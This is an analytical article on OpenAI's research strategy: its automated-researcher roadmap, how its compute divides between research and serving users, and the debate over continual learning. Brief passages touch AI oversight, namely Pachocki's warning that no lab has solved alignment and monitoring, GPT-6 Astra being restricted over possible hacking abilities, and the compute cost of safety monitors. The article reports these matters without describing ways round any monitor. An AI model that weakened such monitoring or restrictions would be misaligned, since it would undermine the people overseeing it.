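Pachocki answered the charge about ChatGPT most directly when the host of Unsupervised Learning asked why Anthropic had done so well with coding. He said that OpenAI's product side had treated coding as secondary, but its research side had not. ChatGPT as it stood in 2023, he said, was one product and did not represent everything the technology could do. Most of the research went into "that future thing", and research priorities had increasingly separated from short-term product strategy. He described the recent product changes as an effort to use what the researchers had built.

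In this account the products moved towards the research, whereas the Financial Times's sources said teams were reorganised around the chatbot. Both could be true, since the newspaper wrote of resources going to the language models that power ChatGPT, and those models also power Codex. Someone who works on video generation loses chips whether executives have ChatGPT or general intelligence in mind.

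Pachocki's remarks earlier in the interview make the two motives even harder to separate. He said that a research manager normally tries not to worry too much about how good the current model is and looks further ahead, but that this was changing because the models were starting to do so much of the research. A better model this month speeds up next month's research, including research on alignment. He felt great urgency about this, and said that he and Chen were spending a lot of time on how to balance it against more distant ideas.

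The argument is serious, and it probably applies to any lab whose researchers rely on its own models. It also means that a scientist who wants faster discoveries and an executive who wants to beat Google would now make many of the same decisions. If OpenAI devotes large amounts of compute to its next language model, outsiders can't tell from that which goal motivated the choice.

### The automated researcher

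The roadmap that Chen mentioned in his reply predated the newspaper's article. In September 2025, more than four months earlier, he and Pachocki told the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that the main goal of their research was an automated researcher. They proposed to measure progress by how long a model could reason productively, which they then put at roughly one to five hours, according to the transcript of a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). They wanted models that could plan over much longer periods and retain what they had learned.

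Pachocki gave dates for the plan on a livestream that autumn. He said OpenAI expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. In April he told Unsupervised Learning that an intern can take a specific technical idea and carry it out, or run an evaluation in a new way. A full researcher, which he did not expect in 2026, could work for much longer on a much vaguer instruction, such as to improve the model's capabilities.

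When the first deadline arrived, OpenAI announced that it had met it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the target, wrote the definition and did the measuring, as its phrase "according to our measurements" acknowledges. It did publish a fair amount of detail:

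- By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a good deal.
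- Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the 3.1 figure as days of research output. That overstates what it measures, because an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. But work inside OpenAI has almost certainly changed, and an agent can need occasional help and still count as an intern. The claim seems reasonable on OpenAI's definition.

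The September target therefore supports Chen's claim to the extent that he named a long-term goal that predated the dispute, and OpenAI reported reaching the first stage on time. It is less clear that the goal counts as the kind of research the critics want, because an automated researcher built from language models and coding agents extends OpenAI's main plan. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. This focus excludes some attractive work even within language models. He wrote that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematics research but did not prioritize this because the automated researcher was more urgent.

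If machines will soon be able to generate and test ideas for themselves, the best way to explore unusual ideas may be to build the machine first. This argument connects the points above, and although neither man has put it in quite these words, Chen came close in June. Asked whether the field needed completely new bets, he told Latent Space that there were some "but probably not that many", because the time left before models could sustain research on their own was short. On that view, turning down an exploratory project in 2026 may only postpone it until an automated researcher can take it up.

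A critic has two good replies. First, the agents have so far mostly helped people carry out work that people chose. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced, and it stressed that humans still set the research priorities. Second, the agents won't end the chip shortage. A researcher with several agents can set up more experiments, each of which needs compute, so the postponed projects could end up in a longer queue. OpenAI itself expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

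The March 2028 target may also slip for reasons unrelated to money. On the day OpenAI published its figures, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, noted that this warning was at odds with the acceleration figures and came three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn also found circular reasoning in the essay, since Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI.

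OpenAI had already slowed some of its work that summer. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra-class models (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the total, even after earlier cuts, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

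So researchers found other uses for most of the chips within a week, which fits Chen's description of an organisation with many more projects than it can fund. In this case the freed compute stayed in research, but it moved from reinforcement learning on one class of models to reinforcement learning on others, and OpenAI did not separate out any exploratory work.

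## Where OpenAI's computing power goes

Outsiders know roughly what OpenAI spends on compute and, less precisely, how it divides that money between R&D and serving users. Their figures come from investor documents, leaked accounts and estimates that combine the two. These figures are good enough to check Chen's claim of a "majority" if foundational research is read as broadly as possible, to mean all R&D. By that definition, he was right about 2024, but the 2025 split is too close to even to tell.

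### The estimate for 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. R&D took roughly 74 per cent of the total. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the R&D spending.

The totals are based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so a $1 billion charge in one year can be part of a larger bill. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which put the 2024 research bill at $2 billion. It then added research and training together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes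 them.

The two-year spread is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the $1 billion was the whole bill, R&D compute came to $4 billion, or 69 per cent of the total. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, it came to $6 billion, or 77 per cent. Some of the charge could also relate to research from earlier years, which would lower the 2024 figure.

Microsoft, which owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, also ran OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot. The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out that inference, which is a bigger gap. Epoch thinks Microsoft's inference may have been smaller than OpenAI's own, but even if the two were equal, R&D would still have taken 58 per cent. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last three months of the year, though Epoch found the total plausible given OpenAI's revenue and large losses.

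Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs in two ways. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges (about 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12) give roughly $390 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million estimate. Epoch judged the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

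For the other models, Epoch estimated how many calculations the training took and converted that into a cost. An H100 chip can do at most about 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second. Suppose it runs at 30 per cent of that speed and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 calculations, Epoch's low estimate for GPT-4o, then takes about 9.4 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million. The estimates can be very uncertain. For Sora Turbo, a version of the video generator, Epoch's high estimate is a hundred times its low one.

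Even so, the main result is hard to overturn. With GPT-4.5 at the top of all three ranges, its training run would have cost almost $1.2 billion, still only about a quarter of spending on R&D compute. This supports Chen's December 2025 remark about exploration only if exploration includes all the other R&D, such as any early work on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Exploratory research in the strict sense could have received anywhere from almost none to a large part of the remaining $4.5 billion.

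### Two companies that had to publish

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those disclosures to repeat Epoch's calculation. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

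The R&D totals for the Chinese companies are more certain than OpenAI's because they come from listing documents. They are also much smaller, at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. The costs of the runs are estimates, though, and much of MiniMax's estimate depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, close to the other two companies' shares. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether followers have a higher share than leaders, which might be expected because followers can copy what leaders have found to work.

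Their figures measure spending, and the share for final runs would be somewhat different if they measured calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. If the chips in OpenAI's final runs were twice as busy as those in the rest of its R&D (a hypothetical ratio), 9.6 per cent of the spending would buy 17.5 per cent of the calculations. A company could honestly report either number, though final runs would be a minority by both measures.

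### The leaked accounts for 2025

The best source for 2025 is OpenAI's unpublished audited accounts. Zitron reported their contents in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and said that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Part of 2025 paid to Microsoft |
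|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgement on the leaked numbers and expected to see final versions when OpenAI listed its shares.

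If the figures are right, R&D made up 56 per cent of OpenAI's costs in 2025, down from 63 per cent in 2024. Chen spoke of "compute and investment", so his statement is consistent with the accounts if "investment" means all spending and "research" means everything in the R&D line.

That line includes much more than chips. Before the accounts leaked, *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending at about $15 billion: $8.3 billion for AI compute, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data, and $1 billion for offices and other computing costs such as networking. Epoch, which published the work, has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic but says the companies do not review its analyses.

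The audited total is about $4 billion higher than Sevilla and colleagues estimated, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. Staff may have cost more than they thought, since OpenAI awarded $6 billion in shares that year and they had to guess how much of it went to researchers. Acquisitions, which they left out, may account for some of the difference. They may also have underestimated compute, since the $10.59 billion that Microsoft received under R&D is more than their figures for AI compute and other computing costs combined. Zitron thinks this payment was most likely for training models, but the documents as he describes them do not break it down.

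The line may also include some of the cost of serving users. Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025) referred to research and development costs "for developing artificial intelligence and for running ChatGPT". This is weak evidence, because it could be loose wording in a short news story.

Cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing what customers pay for, is also an imprecise measure of spending on computing. TechSpot attributed its rise to the likely cost of inference. But OpenAI gives Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20 per cent, which companies would usually count under this heading. On revenue of $13.07 billion, that share is about $2.6 billion, none of which is spent on computing.

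Some inference may also be missing from it. According to Sevilla and colleagues, The Information reported that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. They suspect that OpenAI counted the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing in its accounts for the first half of 2025, since free access is its main form of advertising.

The figures fit this explanation quite well. Inference for paying users ($4.5 billion) and Microsoft's revenue share ($2.6 billion) add up to $7.1 billion, close to the reported cost of revenue. Moving about $4 billion of inference for free users into sales and marketing would also explain why that expense grew fivefold in a year. But Microsoft received only $527 million under sales and marketing, so other cloud companies would have had to run most of the free service.

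### Half, more or less

Depending on how one treats these problems, R&D took anything from about two-fifths to almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

| Method for 2025 | R&D share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| R&D line against cost of revenue | 72% | Includes salaries; probably omits free users |
| R&D part of all payments to Microsoft | 62% | Leaves out other suppliers; may include revenue share |
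| Estimate by Sevilla and colleagues | 49% | Predates the leaked accounts |
| Same estimate, with Microsoft-hosted inference added | 39% | Counts chips that OpenAI doesn't control |

The last row uses a rough adjustment from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that the inference Microsoft runs on OpenAI's models is equivalent to about 25 per cent of OpenAI's own compute, and at most 50 per cent. Chen was talking about how OpenAI uses its chips, so it would be unfair to count Microsoft's inference against his statement.

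Sevilla and colleagues also divided staff pay between R&D and running the models, using 40 per cent as the fraction of compute that goes to inference. Their totals, $8.8 billion for inference and $8.3 billion for R&D, put that fraction at 51 per cent. The 40 per cent is probably left over from before March 2026, when they raised their inference estimate. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) described the split in 2025 as roughly even, with a higher share for R&D in 2024.

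"Roughly even" is probably the best summary of the split, but the leaked accounts suggest that R&D may have received the larger share. If total cloud spending was $16 billion, as the media reported, and inference took $8.8 billion, only $7.2 billion was left for R&D, yet the accounts show $10.59 billion in R&D payments to Microsoft alone. Either the R&D line includes more than R&D compute, or the earlier reports understated how much compute OpenAI was buying for research.

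The fall from about 74 per cent in 2024 is better established than the exact share in 2025, and is the best outside evidence that users were taking up more of OpenAI's capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which drew on The Information, reported that the cost of running the models quadrupled in 2025 and that OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that serving Sora cost roughly $250 million, or about 3 per cent of inference spending.

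Although R&D's share fell, the number of chips it used did not. Epoch AI estimates that spending on R&D compute rose from $5 billion to $8.3 billion, and that OpenAI's total computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to about 1.7 million. Growth in overall R&D spending also seems to have sped up. Reuters reported $6.7 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $12.5 billion for the second half if the half-year figure is comparable with the audited total. The second half covers much of the period in which, according to one of the Financial Times's sources, OpenAI was winding down projects unrelated to language models. If so, those projects did not lose resources because the overall R&D budget was shrinking.

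A high R&D share is also a poor measure of a company's commitment to science, because it depends on how much compute goes to serving users. OpenAI's share would rise if ChatGPT lost half its users, even if the company ran no new experiments. According to comparable figures from Epoch AI for three rivals in 2025, R&D took about 60 per cent of compute at Anthropic ($4.1 billion, against $2.7 billion for inference), 79 per cent at MiniMax and 95 per cent at Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are second-hand, from projections made near the end of the year. Z.ai had the highest share mainly because it had so few users that it spent only $9 million on inference in six months.

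### Figures for 2026

Brockman testified in May, during OpenAI's court case with Elon Musk, that the company expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. This covers both developing models and serving them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). It is about three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also gave a growth rate of threefold a year in November 2026.

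Brockman's total doesn't separate the two uses, but earlier forecasts do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives a projected inference cost of $14.1 billion for 2026. Training would take about 64 per cent of Brockman's $50 billion, or 69 per cent of the two forecasts added together. Training also takes the larger share in the longer forecast, at nearly $440 billion of $665 billion through 2030.

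If OpenAI kept to that plan, Chen's claim of a majority would hold fairly comfortably for 2026 on the broad reading. He made his statement in February, so he may have had the year's plan in mind. But these are forecasts, and OpenAI revises them often. According to The Decoder's figures, OpenAI would burn about $218 billion from 2026 to 2029 and return to positive cash flow in 2030. By September, according to Sacra, the company was projecting $278 billion of cumulative negative cash flow for 2026 to 2030.

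Actual results for the first quarter of 2026 provide one partial check on the inference forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gave a gross margin of 39 per cent, which implies a cost of revenue of about $3.5 billion. Four such quarters would come to $13.9 billion, very close to the forecast. However, revenue grew after March, and the cost of serving customers probably grew with it. The Decoder also reported an operating loss of $9.3 billion for the quarter, which implies other costs of about $11.5 billion, but it gave no separate figure for R&D.

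Safety monitoring now takes compute as well. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, which is only part of what OpenAI runs.

### What the R&D total hides

The ten employees complained about which R&D OpenAI chose, not that it had stopped spending on R&D. None of the figures above can be used to test that complaint, because they all include improving the next ChatGPT model as R&D.

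Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for inference, 7 for final training runs and 63 for other R&D. These numbers are close to Epoch's proportions for 2024, with final runs at a tenth of R&D. The breakdown of the 63 units is unknown, so the splits in this table are hypothetical.

| Use | Narrow programme | Broad programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 30 | 30 |
| Final training runs | 7 | 7 |
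| Other R&D for the main language-model programme | 55 | 33 |
| All other R&D | 8 | 30 |
| Total R&D | 70 | 70 |

In both cases Chen could say that research takes 70 per cent of OpenAI's compute. In the first, only 8 units go to work outside the main language-model programme, including video, robotics and unfamiliar ways of learning. A researcher in one of those fields would find the critics' description accurate in the first case but would have little to complain about in the second. The company's accounts and Epoch's estimates would be the same in both.

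The 8 units would measure exploratory research only approximately, because some of that research concerns language models. An outsider would have to look at individual projects to learn how much exploratory research OpenAI does.

The totals also don't show whether the split has changed. OpenAI could have gone from the broad programme to the narrow one during 2025, cutting other research from 30 units to 8, without changing any of the figures that outsiders can see. If total compute quadrupled over the same period, 8 per cent of the new total would be 32 of the old units, slightly more than the 30 that other research had before. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had not cut exploratory work, even though the researchers' share had fallen by almost three-quarters. Whether the researchers were worse off would depend on how much more compute their experiments now needed.

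### What OpenAI would have to publish

A stock market listing would help answer the simpler question of how much compute goes to R&D. OpenAI has filed for one, but the filing was confidential, so the public cannot see its figures (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, June 2026). In September the company ruled out listing in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

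A prospectus might separate R&D compute from salaries, as the MiniMax and Z.ai documents allowed Epoch to do. It could also show where OpenAI puts free users and Microsoft's revenue share. But investors have little use for a table of speculative projects, and securities rules are unlikely to demand one. To decide between Chen and his critics, OpenAI would have to publish more unusual figures:

- **Compute by type of project and time horizon.** This would replace the invented 55 and 8 with real numbers. The time horizon would help to separate exploratory work from routine improvements.
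- **Approval rates for compute requests**, with separate rates for researchers inside and outside the main programme. If executives approved 60 per cent of requests from one group and 10 per cent from the other, the critics' case would look much stronger. Rates of 35 and 30 per cent would weaken it.
- **The median grant, and how much the researcher had asked for.** An average would mislead. If nine projects get 10 chips each and a tenth gets 910, the average is 100 and the median is 10.
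- **The same figures over time**, from at least the start of 2025, both as shares and in chip-hours. Without them, nobody could tell a recent shift towards ChatGPT from the concentration on a few scalable methods that Pachocki traces back to 2017.

OpenAI probably has most of this already, since Chen and Pachocki keep a ranked list of projects. Labeling the projects would be harder, because someone would have to decide whether, for example, a new memory system for language models is exploratory research or a feature for the next ChatGPT. That decision would be more credible if it came from someone other than the executives who had approved the project.

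## Whether scaled language models are the right bet

A memory system for language models would be hard to label because researchers disagree about how a model should remember things. The Irish Times's unnamed sources said a scientific disagreement also contributed to the stand-off between Tworek and Pachocki over continual learning. Tworek's specific plans are not public, so outsiders can compare only the two men's general views of how models learn.

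### Why a finished model stops learning

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed set of calculations that combine them with text to predict what comes next. During training, a program compares the predictions with the right answers and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, compares it to a blindfolded hiker who feels for the slope and takes small steps towards the bottom of a valley.

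When training ends, the company stops changing the model's parameters, and every user gets the same ones. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters don't change.

The company could resume training with the correction included, but fine-tuning a model for a particular task usually takes thousands of examples and can cost millions of dollars. The harder problem is that new training can damage what the model has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989.

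A model with only two parameters, a and b, can show this. Suppose its answer to the question (x, y) is a·x + b·y, and both parameters start at 1. It has already learned that the answer to (1, 1) is 2, and now it has to learn that the answer to (1, 0) is 3.

| Parameters | Answer to (1, 1); should be 2 | Answer to (1, 0); should be 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new lesson: a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new lesson only: a = 3, b = 1 | 4 | 3 |
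| After training on both lessons: a = 3, b = −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the new lesson alone changes only a, because b is multiplied by zero in that question and so doesn't affect the error. The model then gets the old question wrong, even though training on the two lessons together finds parameters that fit both.

Companies can do the same with real models by mixing old material into the new training data. But they have to keep the old material and pay to train on it again, so mixing in nine old examples for every new one makes the update cost about ten times as much. Nobody can list in advance what an update will disturb, because each parameter in a large model contributes to many facts and skills.

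### Learning from the input, and from notes

A model can also learn without any change to its parameters, by adapting to examples or instructions in its input. This is called in-context learning, and Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made it famous in 2020 with the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. On the TriviaQA quiz, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent of the answers right with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several dozen.

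That kind of learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input, which has a limited size. Developers work around this by letting the model write notes to a file, and the model learns from them again each time it reads them in a later session.

Suppose a wholesaler has an AI assistant check 300 invoices a day, and the staff correct it 2,000 times in six months. Some corrections are simple rules, such as "this supplier quotes prices without tax." Others are hard to put into words, as when an invoice from a familiar supplier looked forged.

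If the assistant keeps notes of about 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the file grows to 100,000 tokens. Reading all of it for every invoice would take 30 million tokens a day. Fetching only the 20 most relevant notes would take 300,000 tokens a day, but the search may miss some. If it finds any given note 95 per cent of the time and an invoice depends on three, the assistant will have all three only about 86 per cent of the time. However, the staff can read, correct and delete the notes, and they can give the same file to next year's model.

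If the assistant learns in its parameters instead, it doesn't need to look anything up. It might also turn 2,000 corrections into a general sense of what a suspicious invoice looks like, which no single note contains. But training on a new supplier in August could make it misapply the tax rule it learned in May, and the staff might not find out until the payments were wrong. The wholesaler would also need its own copy of the parameters, or at least of the changed ones, because other customers should not see its suppliers' prices.

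Notes work well for rules, but learning in the model's parameters seems more promising for skills that people can't easily write down. Much of the disagreement is about how much of what a worker learns on the job consists of such skills.

### What Tworek thinks is missing

Tworek said on the Unsupervised Learning podcast in January 2026 that when current models fail, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He thinks they have no good mechanism for updating what they know after a failure. According to Stellar Moments' summary, a user can paste in the error message, offer encouragement or try another prompt, but the model's knowledge stays the same. He would not call a system artificial general intelligence if it can't get itself unstuck when it runs into difficulty.

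He also described training as fragile. A large training run "explodes" and produces a bad model unless engineers work hard to keep it stable. People, by contrast, rarely start talking gibberish because they have learned something new. This fragility matters a great deal for continual learning, since a model that learned on the job would be training all the time, probably without engineers watching each copy.

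Tworek is also interested in architecture. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. According to The Decoder, Tworek said the industry had committed to the transformer about six years earlier and had been scaling it ever since. He thinks it can still improve but finds entirely new designs more interesting. He also pointed out that models learn before they are put to work, whereas people keep learning as they work.

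Tworek said there are "basically no limits" to how far a model can improve at what its developers train it to do, but he was much less sure how well it does at anything else. Every quarter, each lab finds out what its last model was bad at, adds suitable data and releases a better one. Tworek called this loop powerful but slow, and asked whether another method could achieve more with less data. He allowed that reinforcement learning might still be at an early stage and that more of it might bring broader abilities, but he leaned towards thinking that the field needs something new. He still expected artificial general intelligence by 2029.

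He accuses the few labs that can afford large experiments on continual learning of neglecting it, saying they have been "busy doing other things". This is hard to check from outside, because those labs publish little about what they try and abandon. The accusation could be true even if a lot of small-scale research is happening elsewhere.

### The reply from Pachocki and Brockman

In April the same podcast's host asked Pachocki about the new labs working on continual learning, and mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to pursue it. Pachocki said he was "a little bit confused" by the movement. He said continual learning was "really the thing that we're building", according to the transcript Chiang prints, and denied that OpenAI was ignoring it.

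His argument starts with GPT-3, which he said excited people because it could learn in context. He said this drove the scaling of its successors. Reinforcement learning was then supposed to teach models to learn in context more efficiently, because it rewards success. In a long task, a model succeeds more often if it makes good use of what it found out an hour ago.

Pachocki called reinforcement learning a data-efficient way to improve a model at one task, but said that learning in context is much more efficient. He expects it to get much better. The host suggested that companies might eventually do better by giving their examples to a model as input than by training their own model, which Pachocki found "quite plausible".

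He also had a different explanation for why models get stuck. For long tasks, he said, models need to become intelligent enough to recognise whether they are making progress, and to have access to the right files and tools. Further training and better software could provide both. If he is right, the hopelessness Tworek described is a weakness of particular models that will disappear as they improve.

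Pachocki and Tworek partly mean different things by "continual learning". In-context learning lets a model pick up something new, but Tworek also wants the model to retain it after the input is gone, which in-context learning alone doesn't do. Pachocki can therefore say that OpenAI is building continual learning while Tworek says the company has neglected it, without either misdescribing its work. When asked whether scaling up the present methods was the single best path, Pachocki said that it had brought the most progress so far and that there were more ideas and steps to come.

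Greg Brockman went further in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer suggested that AI agents had recently succeeded because they could write things down, and asked whether that was the end state or models would learn continuously. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether memory has to be "baked into the weights", or even whether the model is a transformer. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, which it might do through a written scratchpad, "soft tokens" (strings of numbers that replace words in the input) or some other method.

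He admitted he was somewhat surprised by how well notes work. He said that two years earlier, people at OpenAI would have said models needed extremely long inputs, but that a scratchpad and a shorter input go "unreasonably far".

From the user's standpoint, Brockman's point is fair if the methods give the same results. In the invoice example they don't, because the notes record the tax rule well but capture the feel for forgeries badly. His view also gives no reason to prefer the transformer. If the architecture is a detail, the only objection to letting a senior OpenAI researcher try a different one would have been the cost.

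Over the year, OpenAI staff had painstakingly written "skills", which are instructions that show models how to do things the company's way. Brockman said later in the interview that a number of these now make Astra perform worse, because the new model finds better ways of working than the instructions describe. Notes can therefore go out of date as the model that reads them improves. But a bad instruction is easier to remove than a bad habit in the parameters, because OpenAI can delete it without more training.

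### Experiments on forgetting

Outside OpenAI, researchers have been testing ways to update parameters with less damage, though on models far smaller than the ones ChatGPT runs on.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model of about 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 new facts, then tested it on questions it could answer before the training. When they updated all the parameters, the score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent of its starting value. It fell by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. With their own method it fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

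Their model has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them at a time. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the model reads often for that fact and seldom for ordinary text. In terms of the two-parameter example, the method changes a number that the old lesson doesn't depend on, which is possible only because the model has so many numbers.

An 11 per cent loss is a big improvement, but a model that learned all year would go through many such rounds. If each round cut the old score by 11 per cent, the score would fall to 31 per cent of its original level after ten rounds.

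Two papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are more encouraging for OpenAI's methods. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, using a language model of 3 billion parameters and a robot-control model. When both methods reached the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning had erased less of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. Reinforcement learning moves them less because the model trains on its own attempts and, among many good solutions, tends to settle on one close to its original answers, while worked examples pull it towards answers from another source.

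Shenfeld and other colleagues followed this up in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They showed a model an example of how to do a task, then trained a copy that had not seen the example to answer as the first one did. This stored the lesson in the copy's parameters. In their tests, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. The main experiments used a model of about 7 billion parameters.

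That result makes the two approaches look more compatible. The method uses in-context learning, which Pachocki favours, to change the model's parameters, as continual learning in Tworek's sense seems to require. OpenAI could add something like it to its existing programme without giving up language models or even transformers.

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a more radical design, "nested learning", in which different layers of a model update at different speeds, so that some adapt quickly to new material while others preserve core knowledge. According to *Nested Learning*, a podcast listing on Poddtoppen, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised the design as a possible paradigm shift. The models in the original 2025 paper had at most about 1.3 billion parameters.

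All these experiments are short, and learning a few skills one after another falls far short of six months in a job. They also don't test Tworek's argument about scale, because the models were small.

### The mathematical results of 2026

The best evidence for the programme Pachocki backed is its models' performance since the stand-off. In April he described the First Proof challenge, for which mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released unpublished problems from their own work and allowed about a week for solutions. An OpenAI researcher manually gave the problems to a model still in training. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and in about an hour the model produced ideas that he said he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

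Much bigger results followed. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark where the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's September report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

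These results are evidence against the prediction that the main plan would stall in 2026. They also weaken Tworek's remark about hopelessness, since famous problems are rarely solved by the first approach. In support of Tworek, The Decoder cited Apple researchers' finding that reasoning models could collapse on problems unlike those in their training, but the researchers had tested models more than a year older than Astra.

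It is less clear that the models learned from their failures. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 300 independent attempts give it about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, even though no attempt benefits from the others. OpenAI could also have let the model take notes on what went wrong. Either would be a good way to prove a theorem, but only taking notes would be a form of learning from experience.

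Tworek would also expect these models to excel at mathematics, because a checker can tell quickly whether a proof is right. He gave books and companies as examples of work with slow feedback, since an author may wait years to learn how a book does in the market and a founder may wait five to ten to learn how a company does. Pachocki thinks the methods will extend to such work, which he compared with very long mathematical problems, where the first day's work is open-ended even though the final goal is clear. The 2026 results make his optimism more believable but don't settle whether the methods will extend that far.

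A proof also doesn't test whether a model retains what it learns over months. A model can disprove a conjecture in topology, and the disproof is just as good if the model's parameters hold no trace of it the next day.

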